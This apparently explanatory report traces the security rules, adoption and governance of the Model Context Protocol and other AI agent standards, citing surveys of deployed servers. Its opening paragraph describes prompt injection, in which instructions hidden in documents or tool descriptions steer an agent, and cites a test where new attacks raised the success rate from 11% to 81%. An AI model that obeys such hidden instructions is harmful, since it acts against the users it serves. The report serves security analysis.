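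Even a correct permission check cannot detect whether someone has misled the model. The model reads documents and tool descriptions as ordinary text and may follow an instruction hidden in them. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported that new attacks of this kind had raised the attack success rate against one agent, built on a 2024 model, from 11% to 81% in a simulated test.

### From company projects to foundations

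Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. An agent that uses A2A publishes a "card" listing its skills and how to log in, and other agents can then send it tasks that may take hours. A travel company's agent could use A2A to pass a booking to a hotel chain's agent, which could use MCP to search the chain's room database.

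In June 2025, Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. That December, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Block and OpenAI also contributed projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Eight companies each paid $350,000, or $2.8 million in all, for influence over the Agentic AI Foundation's strategy, budget and approval of new projects, according to The Stack. They were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another 97 members joined later. But Anthropic said that MCP's governance would stay the same, so paying the fee does not by itself give a company a say over the MCP specification.

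Monthly downloads of MCP's ready-made code exceeded 400 million by July 2026, four times the figure at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). One automated system can download the same package many times a day, so this figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users. Anthropic also listed more than 950 servers in the directory for its Claude applications and said that millions of people used them every day.

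### How the security rules changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol left security largely to implementers. According to the protocol's *Overview* (2024), the core specification did not cover authentication (checking who someone is) or authorisation (checking what they may do), and developers could agree on their own methods. Many early servers ran on the user's own computer, so the omission was less serious than it became once companies put servers on the internet.

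In March 2025 the project added authorisation based on OAuth 2.1, a draft internet standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. In the main example in Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server also ran the login service and issued the tokens. A small developer offering access to a calendar might therefore have had to build a login system too.

The maintainers separated these roles 12 weeks later. In the June version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), an MCP server checks tokens and tells the client which login service issues them. The client must name the server for which it wants a token. Because servers must reject tokens meant for other servers, a malicious server gains little by collecting tokens.

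Microsoft, Okta/Auth0, Stytch, Descope and others worked on the new authorisation rules, according to den.dev's *The New MCP Authorization Specification*. Several of these companies sell login services, so they brought expertise the project needed but also had a commercial interest in a design that sends developers to a separate login service.

The November 2025 version let clients request permissions in stages and recommended a new way for them to identify themselves to login services (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026 the maintainers tightened the rules again. Clients must not reuse credentials from one login service with another, and they must check the name of the service that sent a login response if the response includes that name (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth systems had used these ideas for years.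 The gaps in the first version were therefore probably due more to priorities than to missing knowledge.

Authorisation as a whole is still optional, because a server that publishes weather forecasts has little to protect, and a local server can take its credentials from the computer it runs on. But the maintainers could require a login for any remote server that exposes private data or can change something, and they have not.

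### Surveys of deployed servers

Four surveys give a rough picture of what developers did with these rules. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), written for Astrix, a company that sells security for software credentials, analysed open-source servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined remote servers that already used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested how servers on the public internet behaved, while *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned code listed in the public registry without running it.

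| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | Over 5,200 open-source servers | 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens; 8.5% used OAuth |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, May 2026 | 2,428 servers with OAuth, of which the researchers tested 119 | 46% of the 2,428 let clients register automatically |
| *Exposed by Design*, July 2026 | 640 confirmed servers, of which the researchers tested 414 | 91.8% of those tested had no OAuth |
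| *Same Name, Different Server*, August 2026 | 14,353 scanned servers, from a registry of about 21,650 | 41% of servers in the registry had published more than one version |

OAuth was used by 8.5% of servers in October 2025 and 8.2% in July 2026, but the two samples are too different to prove that adoption stalled. Skverer counted published code, some of which may not be in use. The later team counted live servers that answered requests from strangers, and these may be less protected than average. A server without OAuth may also use another kind of login or offer only public information.

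The July results are still poor. Across the 640 confirmed servers, the researchers found 687 tools that could run commands on the host computer without access controls. They also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities in the 414 servers they tested, or about one for every six servers, though a single server may have had several.

### How far the installed base limits change

MCP's maintainers have shown they can change the protocol quickly. Until July 2026, a client opened a session with a server and then had to attach the session's number to every request. This tied the client to one machine unless the operator built a way to share sessions between machines. The new version removed the opening exchange and the session, so any of the operator's machines can answer any request. Old and new software could not keep working together without changes, yet the project allowed only ten weeks between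 finalizing the text and publishing it.

Servers change quickly too. Half the code repositories in the August census had been updated in the previous 16 days or so. In the July survey, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between one scan and the next. Some may only have been offline, but these servers are still a far less durable installed base than 2G phones and electricity meters were. A new version of a server may not be more secure, however, and in January 2026 Stack Overflow still described the June 2025 rules as more widely implemented than the November ones.

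Some old choices have already become harder to remove. The maintainers now advise against automatic client registration but keep it for login services that do not support the replacement, and nearly half the OAuth servers in the May survey offered it. The check on login responses is another example. Including the sender's name in the response helps stop an attacker who runs one login service from making a client confuse it with another. Many services may not send a name yet, so a client accepts a response without one unless the service has declared that it includes it. This is a mild form of compatibility lock-in, since the maintainers expect to make the name compulsory later.

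The project's new policy requires at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This spares developers from sudden changes, but a feature with a security weakness can normally stay in the specification for a year after the maintainers decide to drop it.

#### Identity

Agent identity is the largest unfinished task. MCP's login process is designed for a person with a browser who can approve access, but an agent may work overnight or start other agents. If a user lets an agent manage email and a calendar, and that agent starts a second one to find a free hour, the second should have permission only to read the calendar. According to the November 2026 roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026), existing servers instead "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

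One improvement is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it. With DPoP, the client must also prove with each request that it has a secret key matching the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The proposal was already under discussion in January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, and the maintainers had still not finished it ten months later.

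They have also moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Accepted proposals must be complete by mid-January, and one that misses that deadline would probably wait for the September release. Existing deployments explain little of this delay, since developers can add a new identity method alongside the old one. They will matter more after the new method is released, because servers that accept pasted keys can continue to accept them.

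#### Permissions and logging

MCP standardizes how software requests permissions, but not the permissions themselves. Each server can define its own permission names, so "files:write" may include deleting files on one server but not on another. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a client cannot safely trust labels from an unknown server. A law requiring standard permission categories would oblige thousands of developers to relabel their tools, which would be tedious but require no new equipment.

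Logging is the area where existing protocols least constrain future safety requirements. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its logging feature, which carried messages from servers to clients, and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a general open standard for monitoring software. They also standardized the names of the fields that let an operator follow one request through several systems. These changes don't require anyone to keep a record of what an agent did. A regulator who wanted such records would not have to replace an established format, but would have to specify what to record and how long to keep it.

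Compatibility is therefore not the main reason developers have been slow to add logins. They have had an OAuth option since March 2025, and using it does not cut them off from clients that support it. But developers have to do the work of adding it, while the harm from a weak server falls largely on its users. The makers of a few large AI applications could change this by refusing to connect to unprotected servers that handle private data.

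### The American initiative on agent standards

The US government has left this work to industry and offered to help. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. He made it industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. It continued to test models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

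CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims:

- help industry develop agent standards and keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies;
- support open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains;
- fund and carry out research on agents' security and identity.

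The first outputs were consultations. CAISI asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST took comments until 2 April on a paper about how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. CAISI also planned meetings from April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will also look for gaps in existing standards, write voluntary guidelines and develop security tests that buyers could use to compare products. The National Science Foundation will fund work on the security of open-source protocols.

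The tests could have the most effect, because the surveys so far measure whether a server has a login and provide much less evidence about whether an agent misuses the access it gets. Voluntary guidelines can also become binding through government contracts, as NIST's cybersecurity controls did for defence suppliers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) notes that copying existing rules makes things simpler for companies but entrenches those rules. If NIST's guidelines followed MCP closely, they would give official standing to protocol choices that no government body had debated.

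CAISI also has two purposes that may conflict. In its announcement, it promises trustworthy agents and refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". A security rule that slowed American companies would serve the first purpose at the expense of the second. CAISI is less likely to produce such a rule because it relies on industry-led standards.

### Competing work

Formal standards bodies, including the ITU's study groups, are also working on agents, but no rival has displaced MCP. ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in April 2025. They cover how organisations should protect a system throughout its life, so a company could follow them and still use MCP.

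IEEE has a project, P3394, on a common interface for agents built on language models. IEEE also inherited an earlier attempt from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, which began writing detailed standards for messages between software agents in 1996 and joined IEEE in 2005. Today's AI companies did not build on those standards. Coming first and having the backing of a recognised standards body did not give the standards influence over later products that had no need to work with the old ones.

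Developers in China started the open-source Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents prove their identity to one another without a single central registry. MCP still lacks a similar feature, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all began supporting it in 2025. Unlike WAPI, the Agent Network Protocol did not come with a government order to use it, and a Chinese company can support both it and MCP.

The IETF, which develops the Internet Protocol, has more influence on MCP's security than any of these. MCP takes its login rules from the IETF's OAuth work, and its maintainers plan to coordinate agent identity with two IETF groups. Chinese and European companies that have no role in running MCP can take part in those groups.

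### Who can approve a change

Anyone can propose a change to MCP. Since July 2025, proposals have had to find a sponsor and then go through draft, review and implementation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Core maintainers decide the direction of the specification, and lead maintainers have the final say. The first lead maintainers were the protocol's two creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, both from Anthropic. The project publishes notes of the core maintainers' meetings, so outsiders can follow its decisions more easily than those of the European committee for the AI Act.

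The group has broadened. In April 2026, for example, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Clare Liguori, a senior engineer at AWS, had become a core maintainer. Working groups, which anyone can help, now do much of the drafting. But a proposal needs the support of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review. Proposals outside the maintainers' priorities face a longer wait and what the roadmap calls "a higher bar for justification".

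No government or company has the formal veto that states have at the ITU, and members don't vote on decisions as they do at 3GPP. This lets the maintainers fix a fault in weeks. It also means that anyone who wants compulsory logins has to persuade a small group of engineers, several of whom work for companies that benefit when new tools are easy to connect. There is no sign that these companies have blocked a security proposal, and the rules have become steadily stricter since 2024.

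Critics can also copy the code and start their own version. They could make every protection compulsory, but their clients would then reject most existing servers, the same problem WAPI had with Wi-Fi. In practice, openness helps critics more by letting them inspect the rules and propose better ones than by letting them start their own version.

Under a recent rule, a change to the MCP specification cannot become final until the project's test suite includes a matching test. This makes stricter requirements easier to enforce. ETSI's ban on GEA-1 had no such test for years. However, MCP's tests apply to the official software kits, and a developer can put a server online without passing any of them.
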